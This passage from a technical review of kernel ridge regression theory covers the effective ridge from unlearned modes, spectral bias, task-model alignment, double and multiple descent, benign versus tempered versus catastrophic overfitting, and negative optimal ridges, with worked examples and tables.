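Mode k is at the threshold when n = ρ/λ_k, which gives

k = (α − 1) n

The number of learned modes therefore grows linearly with n, and the error falls like n^(−(α−1)). For α = 2, a fourfold increase in data cuts the error to a quarter, whereas the fixed-ridge formula predicts that it only halves. The error falls faster because the ridge is made of unlearned modes, so it shrinks as the model learns more of them. Solving the equation for κ gives the same corrected exponent.

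The constants are another matter. The table compares the sharp cutoff with the equation for κ at large n.

| α | Modes learned, sharp cutoff | Rank with learnability one half, equation for κ | Ridge divided by nλ_n, sharp cutoff | Ridge divided by nλ_n, equation for κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10n | 0.10n | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.50n | 0.41n | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.0n | 0.64n | 1.0 | 2.5 |
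| 3 | 2.0n | 0.83n | 0.13 | 1.8 |

The two agree almost perfectly for α = 1.1, a realistic exponent for images. When the spectrum falls faster, the sharp cutoff misses the partly learned modes, just as the plain tail sum does. At α = 3 it implies that a model can learn 2n modes from n examples, which violates the conservation of learnability. Jefferson and colleagues present the estimate as a heuristic. They note that the ridge it produces is about as large as the predicted error, the edge of the range where the plentiful-data formula applies, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

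### When the ridge depends on the input

The equation for κ is easier to solve and more accurate than the sharp cutoff. The gradual procedure, however, lets one drop the assumption of independent Gaussian modes and see what replaces it.

Non-Gaussian modes cause no trouble by themselves. If the removed modes are independent of the ones that remain, the result is the same, because the corrections are of second order in the small eigenvalues. The trouble comes from dependence. Suppose that a removed mode q tends to be large at inputs where some remaining mode is large too. The value h(x) then varies more at those inputs, and so does the noise it stands for. To first order, the ridge after the removal is

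ρ(x) = ρ + λ_q · (average of φ_q² given the values of the remaining modes at x)

If the modes are independent, that average is 1 everywhere and the ridge is uniform again. Otherwise the ridge varies, and the regression gives less weight to training examples where it is high. The diagonal of the weak part of the kernel matrix is then no longer constant.

The ridge can stay uniform even when the modes depend on each other. On a sphere, the linear modes determine all the others, but the weak part's diagonal is constant, so removing all the modes of one degree still gives a uniform ridge. For other inputs with many coordinates, Jefferson and colleagues expect a small correction of order 1/d, because a typical mode is then a sum of many weakly related terms and so is close to Gaussian.

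They tested the idea on a deliberately extreme case with one-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the kernel

K(x, x') = λ_1 x x' + λ_2 (x² − 1)(x'² − 1)

Its two modes are x and x² − 1, up to scale, and the value of one completely determines the other. The target is x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which has no component along either mode, so the eigenlearning equations predict an average prediction of zero. Removing the quadratic mode, however, turns the ridge δ into δ + λ_2(x² − 1)². Examples far from the origin now count for less, and near the origin the target no longer averages to zero against the straight line x. The predicted result is a line with slope

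−[λ_1/(λ_1 + δ/n)] · 120 λ_2/δ

Regressions on many random training sets with n = 100 and δ = 400 showed this shift for positive λ_2 and almost none for λ_2 = 0. At λ_2 = 0.1, the slope is at most 0.03 in size, while the target's typical size is about 11. The effect has to be small here because the derivation requires the removed mode to be unlearnable and much weaker than the ridge. The experiment therefore confirms the mechanism but does not show how much it matters when many dependent modes contribute at once.

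### Extending the argument beyond infinite width

All of this concerns Gaussian processes, which describe networks of infinite width. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) go a step beyond that limit. They study networks trained by gradient descent with added random noise and a penalty on large weights, and add a term proportional to (f̂ − f)⁴ to the squared error. This quartic term, of strength U, can represent the leading effect of finite width or a change in the loss function.

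Their procedure also removes the modes with the smallest eigenvalues first, but after each removal it relabels the remaining modes to restore the list's original length. This relabelling, which Jefferson and colleagues leave out, makes it possible to compare models of different sizes. Physicists call a term relevant if it grows as removal and relabelling are repeated, and irrelevant if it shrinks. Different parts of the quartic term change at different rates, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues assign it a range of growth rates instead of one.

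The calculation assumes a strong explicit ridge from the start and ignores the variation between training sets, so finite data add nothing to the ridge. Only the quartic term changes it. A positive U makes the ridge smaller as modes are removed, whereas the unlearned modes of ridgeless regression make it larger. The work therefore extends the method but does not explain how a ridge arises when none is set explicitly. With U = 0 the ridge stays fixed, and the learning curve follows the slower fixed-ridge exponent that Jefferson and colleagues corrected for the ridgeless case.

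Two of the tests compare the theory with simulated noisy training on power-law data, with U = 0.05:

- **Error in each mode.** The renormalised theory predicted both the average error and its variance more accurately than the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction in U. The largest remaining discrepancies in the average error were for modes near the boundary between learned and unlearned, where the neglected fluctuations matter most.
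- **Matching models of different sizes.** Reducing the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 with the same settings increased the errors. After the ridge and U were adjusted according to the theory, the model with 500 examples had the same average error in each mode as the one with 1,000. Peraza Coppola and colleagues caution that this depended heavily on strong regularisation, a regime in which their theory makes no distinction between training and test error.

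Peraza Coppola and colleagues also predict that the quartic term's effect on the loss fades as a power of n, so networks with different values of U become more alike as n grows. The evidence for this is weaker because it compares an approximate formula with a numerical solution of the same theory. The two agree above about a million examples. Because the corrections fade only as powers of n, they expect them to remain significant at realistic sample sizes. They leave the comparison with real-world networks to future work.

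## In what order are functions learned, and why can more data raise the error?

A kernel's eigenvalues fix the order in which the regression learns its modes. It has learned half of mode i when the threshold κ has fallen to λ_i, and putting κ = λ_i into the equation for κ gives the number of examples this takes:

n = Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + λ_i) + δ/λ_i

Each mode with a larger eigenvalue adds between 1/2 and 1 to the sum, and each mode with a smaller one adds less than 1/2. In the long-tail example, which has 10 modes of eigenvalue 1, 10,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.001 and no explicit ridge, the regression has half-learned a strong mode after 15 examples and a weak mode after about 5,000.

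Canatar and colleagues call this preference spectral bias and prove a precise version of it for noise-free labels. If the target is mode i alone, its error is E_0(1 − L_i)², where E_0 is the same for every mode. The ratio of the errors for modes i and j is therefore

[(λ_j + κ)/(λ_i + κ)]²

Without data, κ is infinite and the ratio is 1. If λ_i is the larger eigenvalue, the ratio falls steadily towards (λ_j/λ_i)² as more examples lower κ, so mode i has the lower error at every sample size above zero.

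The order is not strict, because modes with similar eigenvalues are learned over overlapping ranges of n. Taking a mode from 10% to 90% learned requires κ to fall by a factor of 81, which for a power-law spectrum with exponent 2 means nine times as many examples. Simon and colleagues also show that, at zero ridge, each new example raises the total learnability by one, and mode i's share of that increase is proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), which is largest for half-learned modes. In the long-tail example at n = 10, the ten strong modes together account for 28% of the increase from the next example. At n = 100 they account for only 1%, because they are almost fully learned.

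### Targets that suit the kernel

Spectral bias helps only if the target lies mostly in modes with large eigenvalues. Canatar's group measures this with the cumulative power

C(ρ) = Σ_{i≤ρ} v_i² / Σ_i v_i²

the share of the target's mean square in the first ρ modes. A curve that climbs quickly towards 1 means that the task suits the kernel, a property they call task-model alignment.

They prove that if one target's C(ρ) lies above another's at every ρ, its error as a fraction of its mean square is lower at every n. The theorem assumes noise-free labels and the same kernel and input distribution for both targets. The proof uses the fact that the relative error is an average of E_0(1 − L_i)² weighted by the target's power in each mode. This quantity is smaller for earlier modes, so moving power to an earlier mode lowers the average. Label noise doesn't change the ranking of two targets with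 equal mean square, because it adds the same E_0 ε² to both errors. The result relies on the eigenlearning formula, and so on its Gaussian approximation.

The theorem does not rank two targets whose curves cross, and which one is learned better can change with n. In one example, the spectrum is λ_i = i^(−2) and the ridge is zero. Target A lies entirely in mode 10, while target B has half its power in mode 1 and half in mode 100. With 5 examples, the average prediction misses 79% of A's power and 50% of B's. With 50 examples, it misses 0.8% of A's and 41% of B's.

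Canatar and colleagues caution that comparing two kernels on one target is also harder, because the eigenvalues change along with C(ρ). They compared two tasks on handwritten digits, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, for which the eigenvalues were nearly the same. C(ρ) rose faster for the easier 0-versus-1 task, which needed fewer examples.

### As many examples as modes

More data always lowers the bias, because every learnability rises with n, but it can raise the variance. The simplest example is a kernel with exactly N modes, all with eigenvalue λ. Linear regression on N independent features of equal variance is a special case.

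Write c = n/N. At zero ridge and c < 1, the equation for κ gives every mode the learnability c, so E_0 = 1/(1 − c). When c > 1, κ is zero, the regression has learned every mode fully and E_0 = c/(c − 1). For a target with mean square 1, the test error is

(1 − c) + ε²/(1 − c) for c < 1

ε² c/(c − 1) for c > 1

Without label noise, the error falls linearly with n and reaches zero at n = N. With any label noise, the error diverges at n = N. It begins to rise at c = 1 − ε, well before this peak, and falls again beyond n = N. Researchers call such a curve double descent, although the term more often refers to the error curve of a model that grows while the data stay fixed.

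If n is less than N, many functions fit the labels exactly, and the regression can pick one with a small norm. If n is greater than N, no function fits all the noisy labels, so the regression averages the noise. At n = N exactly one function fits, and reproducing the noise usually takes very large coefficients. Simon and colleagues call the kernel overconfident in this case, because all n units of learnability go to the top n modes. The earlier short-tail example, with 110 modes and 100 examples, was close to this peak in the error, which is why its E_0 was 11.

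A ridge removes the divergence. Measure the explicit ridge relative to the sum of the eigenvalues, δ̃ = δ/(Nλ), and the noise relative to the target's mean square, ε̃². Canatar and colleagues find that the error, without the noise in new labels and as a fraction of the target's mean square, is

(κ̃² + ε̃² c) / ((κ̃ + c)² − c)

κ̃ = ½ [1 + δ̃ − c + √((1 + δ̃ − c)² + 4δ̃c)]

where κ̃ is the effective ridge in the same relative units. At c = 1 and a small ridge, the error is about ε̃²/(2√δ̃), so even a ridge of 1% limits the peak to roughly five times the noise. A larger ridge removes the peak altogether. The error rises somewhere along the curve only if

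ε̃² > g(δ̃) when δ̃ < 1, or ε̃² > 1 + 2δ̃ when δ̃ ≥ 1

g(δ̃) = 3δ̃ [3δ̃ + 2 − 2√((1 + δ̃)(1 + 9δ̃)) cos θ]

θ = ⅓ (π + arctan[8√δ̃ / (9δ̃(3δ̃ + 2) − 1)])

with the arctangent between 0 and π. The function g rises from 0 at zero ridge to 0.08 at δ̃ = 0.01, 0.57 at δ̃ = 0.1 and 3 at δ̃ = 1. In simulations with 800 Gaussian features, the measured errors followed the formula closely. The error is lowest when δ̃ = ε̃², whatever the sample size.

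### The running example at ten examples

Without the weak modes, the running example is an equal-eigenvalue kernel with N = 10. The target again has mean square 1 in the strong modes, and the noise variance is 0.25. The table shows the predicted test error, which now includes the noise in new labels.

| n | Strong modes only, δ = 0 | Strong modes only, δ = 1 | Strong modes and long tail, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
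| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | diverges | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

(With so few modes the formula is only a rough guide near the peak. For Gaussian modes, the exact average in the second column is infinite at 9, 10 and 11 examples.)

With the long tail at n = 10, κ is about 1.62 and the effective ridge is about 16.2. The weak modes contribute 10 of this and the unlearned shares of the strong modes contribute the rest. The strong modes have a learnability of 0.38, E_0 is 1.17 and the test error is 0.74. The regression still fits all ten noisy labels exactly, but it has learned less than half of each strong mode, so the fit does not rely only on the ten strong coefficients. By the condition above, an explicit ridge of about 0.4 would have been enough to remove the peak.

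The weak modes only delay the peak, though. The predicted error falls to 0.267 at around 330 examples, rises back to 0.50 at 5,000 and diverges at 10,010, the total number of modes. With infinitely many modes, the error need not diverge, but it can still have smaller peaks.

### Error that rises from the first example

A target in a weak mode can do worse with a few examples than with none. Simon and colleagues point to published learning curves that climb immediately, without the initial fall of double descent. Expanding the error formula around n = 0 shows why. Write T = δ + Σ_j λ_j. The first few examples give mode i a learnability of nλ_i/T and raise E_0 to 1 + n Σ_j λ_j²/T². The error for a target made of mode i, which is 1 without data, therefore changes with each example by

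(1/T) · (Σ_j λ_j²/T − 2λ_i)

and it rises if

λ_i < Σ_j λ_j² / (2(δ + Σ_j λ_j))

The regression mistakes the target for stronger modes that happen to agree with it on the few examples available.

The formula can be checked against the circle kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 1/k², where the exact prediction from one example is a bump through that example's label. The bump's mean square adds Σ_j λ_j²/T² = 0.17 to the error, and its overlap with the target lowers the error by 2λ_i/T. The sum of these two terms is exactly the change that the formula gives. After one example, the error is 0.71 for a wave of frequency 1, 1.06 for frequency 2 and 1.17 for frequency 10. By the condition, the error rises at first when the eigenvalue is below 0.37, which is the case for every wave of frequency 2 or higher.

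In the long-tail example the boundary is 0.25, and the strong modes lie above it. But the error for a noise-free target in one weak mode rises from 1 to about 1.21 at n = 20, is still 1.08 at n = 100, and returns to 1 at about n = 300.

Double descent needs a spectrum that ends or drops sharply, but the error rises early with any spectrum if the target's eigenvalue is small enough. Label noise widens the range of such targets because it multiplies the term Σ_j λ_j²/T by 1 + ε̃². For equal eigenvalues, the error then rises from the start when ε̃² > 1 + 2δ̃, which is the second part of Canatar's condition.

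### Steps on a high-dimensional sphere

When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the roughly d^L/L! polynomial modes of degree L share one eigenvalue. Kernel regression therefore learns one degree at a time, and each degree behaves like the equal-eigenvalue model.

Let N_L be the number of modes of degree L, Λ_L the sum of their eigenvalues and P_L the mean square of the target's degree-L part. Set c = n/N_L and let d grow with c fixed. By then the regression has learned all lower degrees, and it has learned almost nothing of the higher ones. Canatar and colleagues show that the error, again without the noise in new labels, is

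P_L · (κ̃² + ε̃_L² c) / ((κ̃ + c)² − c) + Σ_{k>L} P_k

with κ̃ as before, and with a relative ridge and a relative noise of

δ̃_L = (δ + Σ_{k>L} Λ_k) / Λ_L

ε̃_L² = (ε² + Σ_{k>L} P_k) / P_L

The higher degrees thus act as both ridge and noise. (A later line of the paper starts the ridge sum at k = L, which would add 1 to δ̃_L.)

The learning curve has steps. When n is far above N_L and far below N_(L+1), the error stays near the power above degree L, as in the theorem Misiakiewicz and Montanari present. The next drop comes only when n reaches the order of d^(L+1). Each step can have a peak near c = 1 + δ̃_L, under the condition above with δ̃_L and ε̃_L² in place of δ̃ and ε̃². A curve with several peaks shows multiple descent.

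For the exponential kernel exp(x·x') on points of length 1 in high dimension, Λ_k is close to 1/k!, which gives relative ridges of 0.72, 0.44 and 0.31 at the linear, quadratic and cubic steps. At the linear step, g(0.72) is about 2.4, so even without label noise the error curve has a bump near n = d if the target's higher-degree power is more than 2.4 times its linear power.

This kernel regularises later steps less than earlier ones. If Λ_k instead falls as a power, k^(−s), then without an explicit ridge, the ridge δ̃_L is about L/(s − 1), which grows from step to step. Canatar and colleagues also calculate that deeper ReLU networks have flatter NTK spectra and hence larger relative ridges at the low degrees. They tested the predicted peaks with a Gaussian kernel in 100 dimensions, varying the kernel's width to change the ridge that its tail supplies. The peaks appeared near n = N_L, as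 predicted, and a larger ridge suppressed them.

Between the peaks the noise does little harm. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, take n of order d^γ and prove that at zero ridge, for γ between whole numbers L and L + 1, the error due to label noise is of the order of

d^(L−γ) + d^(γ−L−1)

The terms match N_L/n, the error due to estimating the learned coefficients from noisy labels, and n/N_(L+1), the error due to the spikes that carry the fit through each label. Their sum is of order one when γ is a whole number and smallest, of order d^(−1/2), halfway between whole numbers. The same balance explains where the error is lowest in the long-tail example. With 10 strong and 10,000 weak modes, 10/n + n/10,000 is smallest at n = 316.

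### Steps without the sphere

Real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere, but the steps also appear in some other settings. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending to Product Kernels*, study kernels that are products of d one-dimensional kernels, one for each of d independent coordinates. One example is the Gaussian kernel on Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates may have different variances within fixed limits. In each one-dimensional kernel, each eigenvalue is about d times smaller than the one before. A mode that varies in i coordinates then has an eigenvalue of order d^(−i), and there are about d^i such modes, as on the sphere.

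Zhou's group calculates that when the ridge is well chosen and the target's kernel norm stays bounded as d grows, the error is of order 1/d from n = d to n = d². The linear part of such a target has a mean square of at most order 1/d, and estimating its d coefficients from noisy labels adds an error of about d/n, so learning the linear part lowers the error only once n exceeds d². The error then falls to order 1/d² at n = d³ and stays there until n = d⁴.

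They describe this as multiple descent, but the error never rises. What goes up and down as n grows is the exponent r in the error rate n^(−r). Their theorems also require an explicit ridge that grows without limit, whereas the tail of a bounded kernel adds at most a constant to the ridge. The results therefore confirm the staircase for a wider class of kernels but give no evidence about the ridge that unlearned modes supply.

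### Data with uneven directions

Photographs and text vary far more along some directions than others. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) models this with Gaussian inputs whose variance along direction j is proportional to j^(−a), scaled so that the variances sum to 1. The kernel is a function of the inner product, K(x, x') = Σ_m h_m (x·x')^m. The paper shows that, up to constants, the eigenvalue of a mode of degree m is h_m times the product of the variances of the m directions it uses, where the same direction can be used more than once.

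This spreads out the groups of equal eigenvalues. For a below 1, the largest variance is of order d^(−(1−a)) and the smallest of order 1/d. The eigenvalues of degree m thus run from about d^(−m(1−a)) down to d^(−m). A gap remains between degrees m and m + 1 only if

a < 1/(m + 1)

so any unevenness closes all but finitely many gaps, and for a above 1/2 even the quadratic modes overlap with the linear ones.

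*Learning between the peaks* (2026), which includes Wortsman and Loureiro among its authors, calculates the learning curves for polynomial kernels of this kind. When a < 1 and n is of order d^L for a whole number L, the higher powers of the kernel still act as a ridge, of size

δ + Σ_{m>L} h_m

which is the same as for even data. The noise peaks also stay at whole-number powers of d, because most modes of degree m use directions of typical variance 1/d, however strong the leading directions are. But the peaks shrink as a grows, since the modes of one degree no longer cross the threshold together. The valleys fill in as well, so the curve flattens.

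The damping is gradual at first. For the exponential series cut off at a high degree, with n = d and zero ridge, the formulas give a label-noise error of 0.24ε² for even data, 0.22ε² for a = 0.5 and 0.09ε² for a = 0.9. These values are limits for large d, and when a is close to 1 they are inaccurate unless d is extremely large.

The steps in the target's error can occur at different sample sizes from the noise peaks. If the target depends mainly on the leading directions, the regression learns its degree-m part with about d^(m(1−a)) examples instead of d^m. With a = 0.25, the quadratic part takes about d^1.5 examples. The noise peak for quadratic modes still comes at d², after the model has learned the quadratic part, so more data raises the error through modes that hardly matter to the target. If the target's power is spread widely over the directions, its steps stay at d^m, although unevenness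 still speeds up learning within a step.

When a > 1, the sum of j^(−a) converges, so the effective number of input directions stays fixed as d grows. The kernel's eigenvalues then follow a power law with the same exponent a, up to logarithms. The effective ridge at δ = 0 therefore shrinks roughly like n^(1−a) and does not level off between steps. The error due to label noise becomes proportional to ε²(a − 1) and does not depend on n, so it has no peaks or valleys. For a target concentrated on the leading directions, the remaining error falls smoothly as a power of n.

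## When is it harmless to fit noisy labels exactly?

Ridgeless regression always fits the label noise, but how much this raises the test error varies widely. On a high-dimensional sphere, the increase nearly vanishes between the peaks. In the short-tail example, fitting the noise pushed the test error to more than twice that of always predicting zero.

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by how their test error behaves as n grows and the data distribution stays fixed. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the noise variance ε², the lowest achievable value. It is tempered if the error settles at a finite value above ε², and catastrophic if the error grows without limit. Copying the label of the nearest training example is tempered, because each prediction carries the noise of one training label and the error tends to 2ε². Fitting a polynomial of degree n − 1 through n points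 is catastrophic. A benign method that fits every label has to confine the noise to narrow spikes, as the long tail does.

In kernel regression, the harm from fitting noisy labels exactly depends on the overfitting coefficient E_0, which multiplies the error from noise and unlearned signal. If the kernel can represent the target, the unlearned signal goes to zero as the threshold κ does, and the test error tends to the noise variance ε² times the limit of E_0. Overfitting is therefore benign if E_0 tends to 1, tempered if it tends to a finite constant above 1, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

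### The price of leaving out the ridge

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that E_0 is also an upper bound on the cost of overfitting. This cost is the ratio of the ridgeless test error to the lowest test error that any ridge δ ≥ 0 can reach.

The proof uses the eigenlearning formula, which gives the test error at any ridge as an overfitting coefficient times the sum of the missed signal and the noise. The coefficient is always at least 1, and the sum is smallest at δ = 0, because adding a ridge leaves more of every mode unlearned. The lowest test error over all ridges is therefore at least the sum at δ = 0, which equals the ridgeless error divided by E_0.

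This bound does not depend on the target. No other target-free bound can be lower, because when the target is zero, the best ridge is infinitely large and the ratio is exactly E_0. The test error combines the effect of a poorly suited kernel with the effect of fitting the labels exactly, and the ratio separates them. A kernel that suits the target badly can have a large error and an E_0 close to 1. Fitting every label exactly then does almost no harm, since no ridge would have reduced the error much.

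### The rate at which the effective ridge shrinks

Differentiating the equation for κ shows what E_0 measures. Treat n as continuous and hold δ fixed. The equation Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n then gives

1 = −(dκ/dn) · [Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ)² + δ/κ²]

Multiplied by κ, the square bracket becomes Σ_i L_i(1 − L_i) + δ/κ, which equals n − Σ_i L_i². Since E_0 = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²), it follows that

E_0 = −(n/κ) · dκ/dn

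If κ falls by E_0 percent for each 1% increase in data, the effective ridge nκ falls by E_0 − 1 percent. In the long-tail example, going from 100 to 101 examples lowers the effective ridge by about 0.1%, which matches E_0 = 1.098 at n = 100. Fitting noisy labels exactly therefore adds little test error when the effective ridge hardly depends on the amount of data.

For power-law eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−α) and no explicit ridge, κ is proportional to n^(−α), so E_0 tends to α. The test error therefore tends to αε², of which (α − 1)ε² comes from fitting the noise. Mallinar and colleagues first obtained this result from two integrals whose complicated terms cancel, and they suspected that there was a simpler derivation.

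Other spectra are as easy to classify:

- A fixed explicit ridge δ makes any kernel benign. The effective ridge can never drop below δ, so it has to stop shrinking.
- For λ_i = e^(−i), the threshold falls like e^(−n) and E_0 grows like n, which is catastrophic.
- For λ_i = 1/(i log^a i) with a > 1, the effective ridge falls only like a power of log n, and E_0 − 1 is about (a − 1)/ln n. This is benign, but the approach is slow. With a = 2, fitting the noise still costs roughly 7% of its variance at a million examples.

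Mallinar's group knew of no common kernel on inputs of fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall as slowly as in the last case. The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel follow a power law with α = (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the surface that the inputs fill, and those of the NTK of a ReLU network on a sphere decay at the same rate. Fitting the noise then adds ε²/d to the test error, which is the full noise variance when d = 1 and a tenth of it when d = 10.

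### How ridge-like is the tail?

Zhou and Vardi's group turn this into a test that uses the eigenvalues alone. They use the effective rank that Barzilai and Shamir call r, now computed for every possible cut k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, the effective rank r_k is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the (k+1)-th. It is the number of modes as strong as the (k+1)-th that would give the same sum. For a fixed kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to 0 as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

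The inverse of this ratio, r_k/k, measures how ridge-like the tail is. It compares the tail sum with k times the first weak eigenvalue, whereas the earlier test of the tail's strength used n in place of k. If r_k/k is large, the tail acts as a ridge on every weak mode. If it is small, the model learns the leading weak modes from noisy labels without regularisation to shrink their coefficients.

| Eigenvalues | k/r_k for large k | E_0 for large n | Overfitting |
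|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log² i) | 1/ln k | tends to 1 | benign |
| i^(−α) | α − 1 | tends to α | tempered |
| e^(−i) | 0.63 k | grows like n | catastrophic |

Mallinar's group had conjectured that power-law spectra lie on the border between benign and catastrophic ones, but proved this only in particular cases. The criterion settles the question within the Gaussian approximation, but it does not classify spectra for which k/r_k has no limit.

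For a finite sample, the same paper proves a bound that holds for every cut k below n with k + r_k above n:

E_0 ≤ 1 / [(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + r_k))]

The first factor accounts for the error from estimating k strong coefficients from noisy labels, and the second accounts for the error from the spikes. The bound is close to the true value in the running example, where n = 100 and the cut falls after the 10 strong modes. For the long tail, r_k is 10,000 and the bound is 1.12, against a true value of 1.10. For the short tail, r_k is 100 and the bound is 12.2, against 11.1.

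This bound does not require a fixed spectrum, so it also covers inputs whose dimension d grows with n. Ridgeless regression with the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic when d is fixed, but the same kernel on a sphere has E_0 close to 1 when d grows and n lies between two whole-number powers of d. Both results are limits of the same formula, and the size of d relative to n determines which is the better guide in practice. Mallinar and colleagues take the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues to fall like exp(−i^(2/d)), which makes E_0 grow like n^(2/d) for d above 2. For d = 10, a thousand times more data raises E_0 only about fourfold.

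### Experiments with labels of pure noise

To test the classification, Mallinar and colleagues drew inputs evenly from spheres of several dimensions and gave them labels of pure Gaussian noise with variance 1. The right answer is the zero function, so any error against clean labels comes from fitting noise. As n grew, three kernels behaved as the theory predicts:

- The Gaussian kernel with an explicit ridge of 0.1 was benign, with an error that headed towards zero.
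- The Laplace kernel without a ridge was tempered, with an error that levelled off.
- The Gaussian kernel without a ridge was catastrophic. Its error eventually climbed, but in higher dimensions it was lower at each n and began to climb later, as the slow growth of n^(2/d) suggests.

The group also tested the value α by building kernels with exact power-law spectra and random Gaussian modes. At n = 1,024, the test error was close to α times the noise variance across a range of exponents. This set-up satisfies the theory's assumptions by construction, so the result confirms the calculation but not its relevance to real kernels. For the Laplace kernel, the group found that the error at large n appears to fall in proportion to 1/d.

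### What survives without the Gaussian assumption

The theory can be checked exactly for the Laplace kernel on a line. When the inputs are dense, ridgeless regression with this kernel joins neighbouring points by straight lines. At a fraction t of the way between two training inputs, the prediction contains noise of variance ((1 − t)² + t²)ε², which averages 2ε²/3. The formula for α = 2 gives ε². The theory therefore predicts the right kind of overfitting but overstates the error from noise by half, because it treats the modes as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not for neighbouring inputs on a line.

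Proofs under weaker assumptions give the same division, up to constants. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* replaces the Gaussian modes with independent sub-Gaussian ones, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. With high probability, the error stays between two positive constants for power-law eigenvalues and grows at least in proportion to n for exponentially falling ones. For power-law eigenvalues and independent modes, *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the error, with the same rates as in the Gaussian case.

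In practice, the modes are not independent, and this can matter. The proof for power laws needs the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to be at least of the order of nλ_n. The first of these two papers found a much smaller value when the modes were sine or cosine functions. It also compared two kernels with power-law spectra on a two-dimensional disk. The error of the Laplace kernel stayed tempered, while that of the NTK of a network with one hidden layer grew with the sample size. The paper concludes that the spectrum alone does not determine whether the error stays tempered, and it leaves open why the two kernels differ. A tiny smallest eigenvalue is not the whole explanation, because the Laplace kernel also had one on Gaussian inputs, where its error remained tempered.

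Lu and colleagues study kernels on high-dimensional spheres without the Gaussian assumption, lowering the ridge from its best value to zero. For targets up to a certain smoothness, the error keeps the best achievable order down to zero ridge. For smoother targets, the error becomes larger by a power of d before the ridge reaches zero.

The threshold comes from the error in estimating the d linear coefficients, which is about d/n, or d^(−1/2) when n is of the order of d^1.5. If the linear part of the target has a mean square below that, it is better left unlearned, but the tail's ridge is too weak to keep the model from learning it, so a larger explicit ridge is needed.

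### When the tail regularises too much

The tail can also err in the other direction. The rule of Canatar and colleagues that the relative ridge should equal the relative noise also holds at each step of the learning curve on a sphere, where the unlearned modes count towards both. Let Λ be the sum of the eigenvalues in the group of modes being learned, P the target's power in that group, S the tail sum and P_S the target's power in the tail. Test error is lowest when

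(δ + S)/Λ = (ε² + P_S)/P

If the target matches the kernel, so that its power in each group equals the sum of that group's eigenvalues, the best explicit ridge is exactly ε². The tail then adds as much ridge as the target's unlearned part requires. This is the Bayesian case, in which the target is a typical draw from the process that the kernel describes. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) restates the result that tuned ridge regression is then the best of all methods under squared error.

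If the target lies entirely in the learned modes, P_S is zero and the best ridge is

δ = Λε²/P − S

which is zero when the tail sum happens to equal Λε²/P and negative when the tail sum is larger. In the running example, Λ = 10, P = 1, ε² = 0.25 and S = 10. The strong modes need a total ridge of 2.5, the tail supplies 10, and the best explicit ridge is −7.5.

A negative ridge subtracts a constant from the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which makes the regression overshoot the labels instead of fitting them exactly. Each prediction moves past its label, away from the value the regression would have predicted without that example. This only works while every eigenvalue of K_n + δI stays positive.

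The formula assumes an infinitely long tail, and the long tail of the running example has just 10,000 modes. Solving the eigenlearning equations directly gives a different picture:

| Explicit ridge | Infinite tail, n = 100 | 10,000 weak modes, n = 100 | 10,000 weak modes, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.509 |
| −2 | 0.280 | 0.284 | 0.483 |
| −7.5 | 0.277 | 0.342 | 0.433 |

At n = 100 the best ridge for the finite tail is about −2.1, and it lowers the test error by only 0.4%. A ridge of −7.5 would raise the error by a fifth, because the eigenvalues of the tail's kernel matrix run from about 8.1 to 12.1, and subtracting 7.5 leaves a range from 0.6 to 4.6, which is no longer close to constant. At n = 20 the tail's eigenvalues are more nearly equal. The best ridge is then about −7.0 and cuts the error by 15%, so with this kernel over-regularisation is a problem at small sample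 sizes.

For any spectrum, one can differentiate the test error to find out whether a little more ridge would help. It does if

(test error/n) · Σ_i L_i²(1 − L_i) > Σ_i L_i(1 − L_i)² v_i²

The left side is proportional to the drop in variance and the right side to the rise in bias. At n = 100 and zero ridge, the left side is 0.0046 and the right side is 0.0087, so the effective ridge is already too large. Half of the left side comes from the weak modes, which contain no signal but still pick up noise. This is why less can be subtracted from the ridge with the finite tail than with the infinite one. A positive ridge would help if the noise variance, which is 0.25 here, were above 0.48. The infinite-tail formula gives a threshold of 1.

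Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez drew wide attention to negative ridges in 2020, when they observed that the best penalty could be negative on real data with more features than examples. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) derived when this happens for linear regression in which the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. The best ridge is negative when the noise is low and the target depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. It is never negative when there are fewer features than examples, when all features have equal variance, or when the target's coefficients are equally large on average in every direction. The last exception is the matching case above, because equal coefficients give each mode a power proportional to its eigenvalue. Their simulations with 300 examples and 600 features agreed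 with the formulas.

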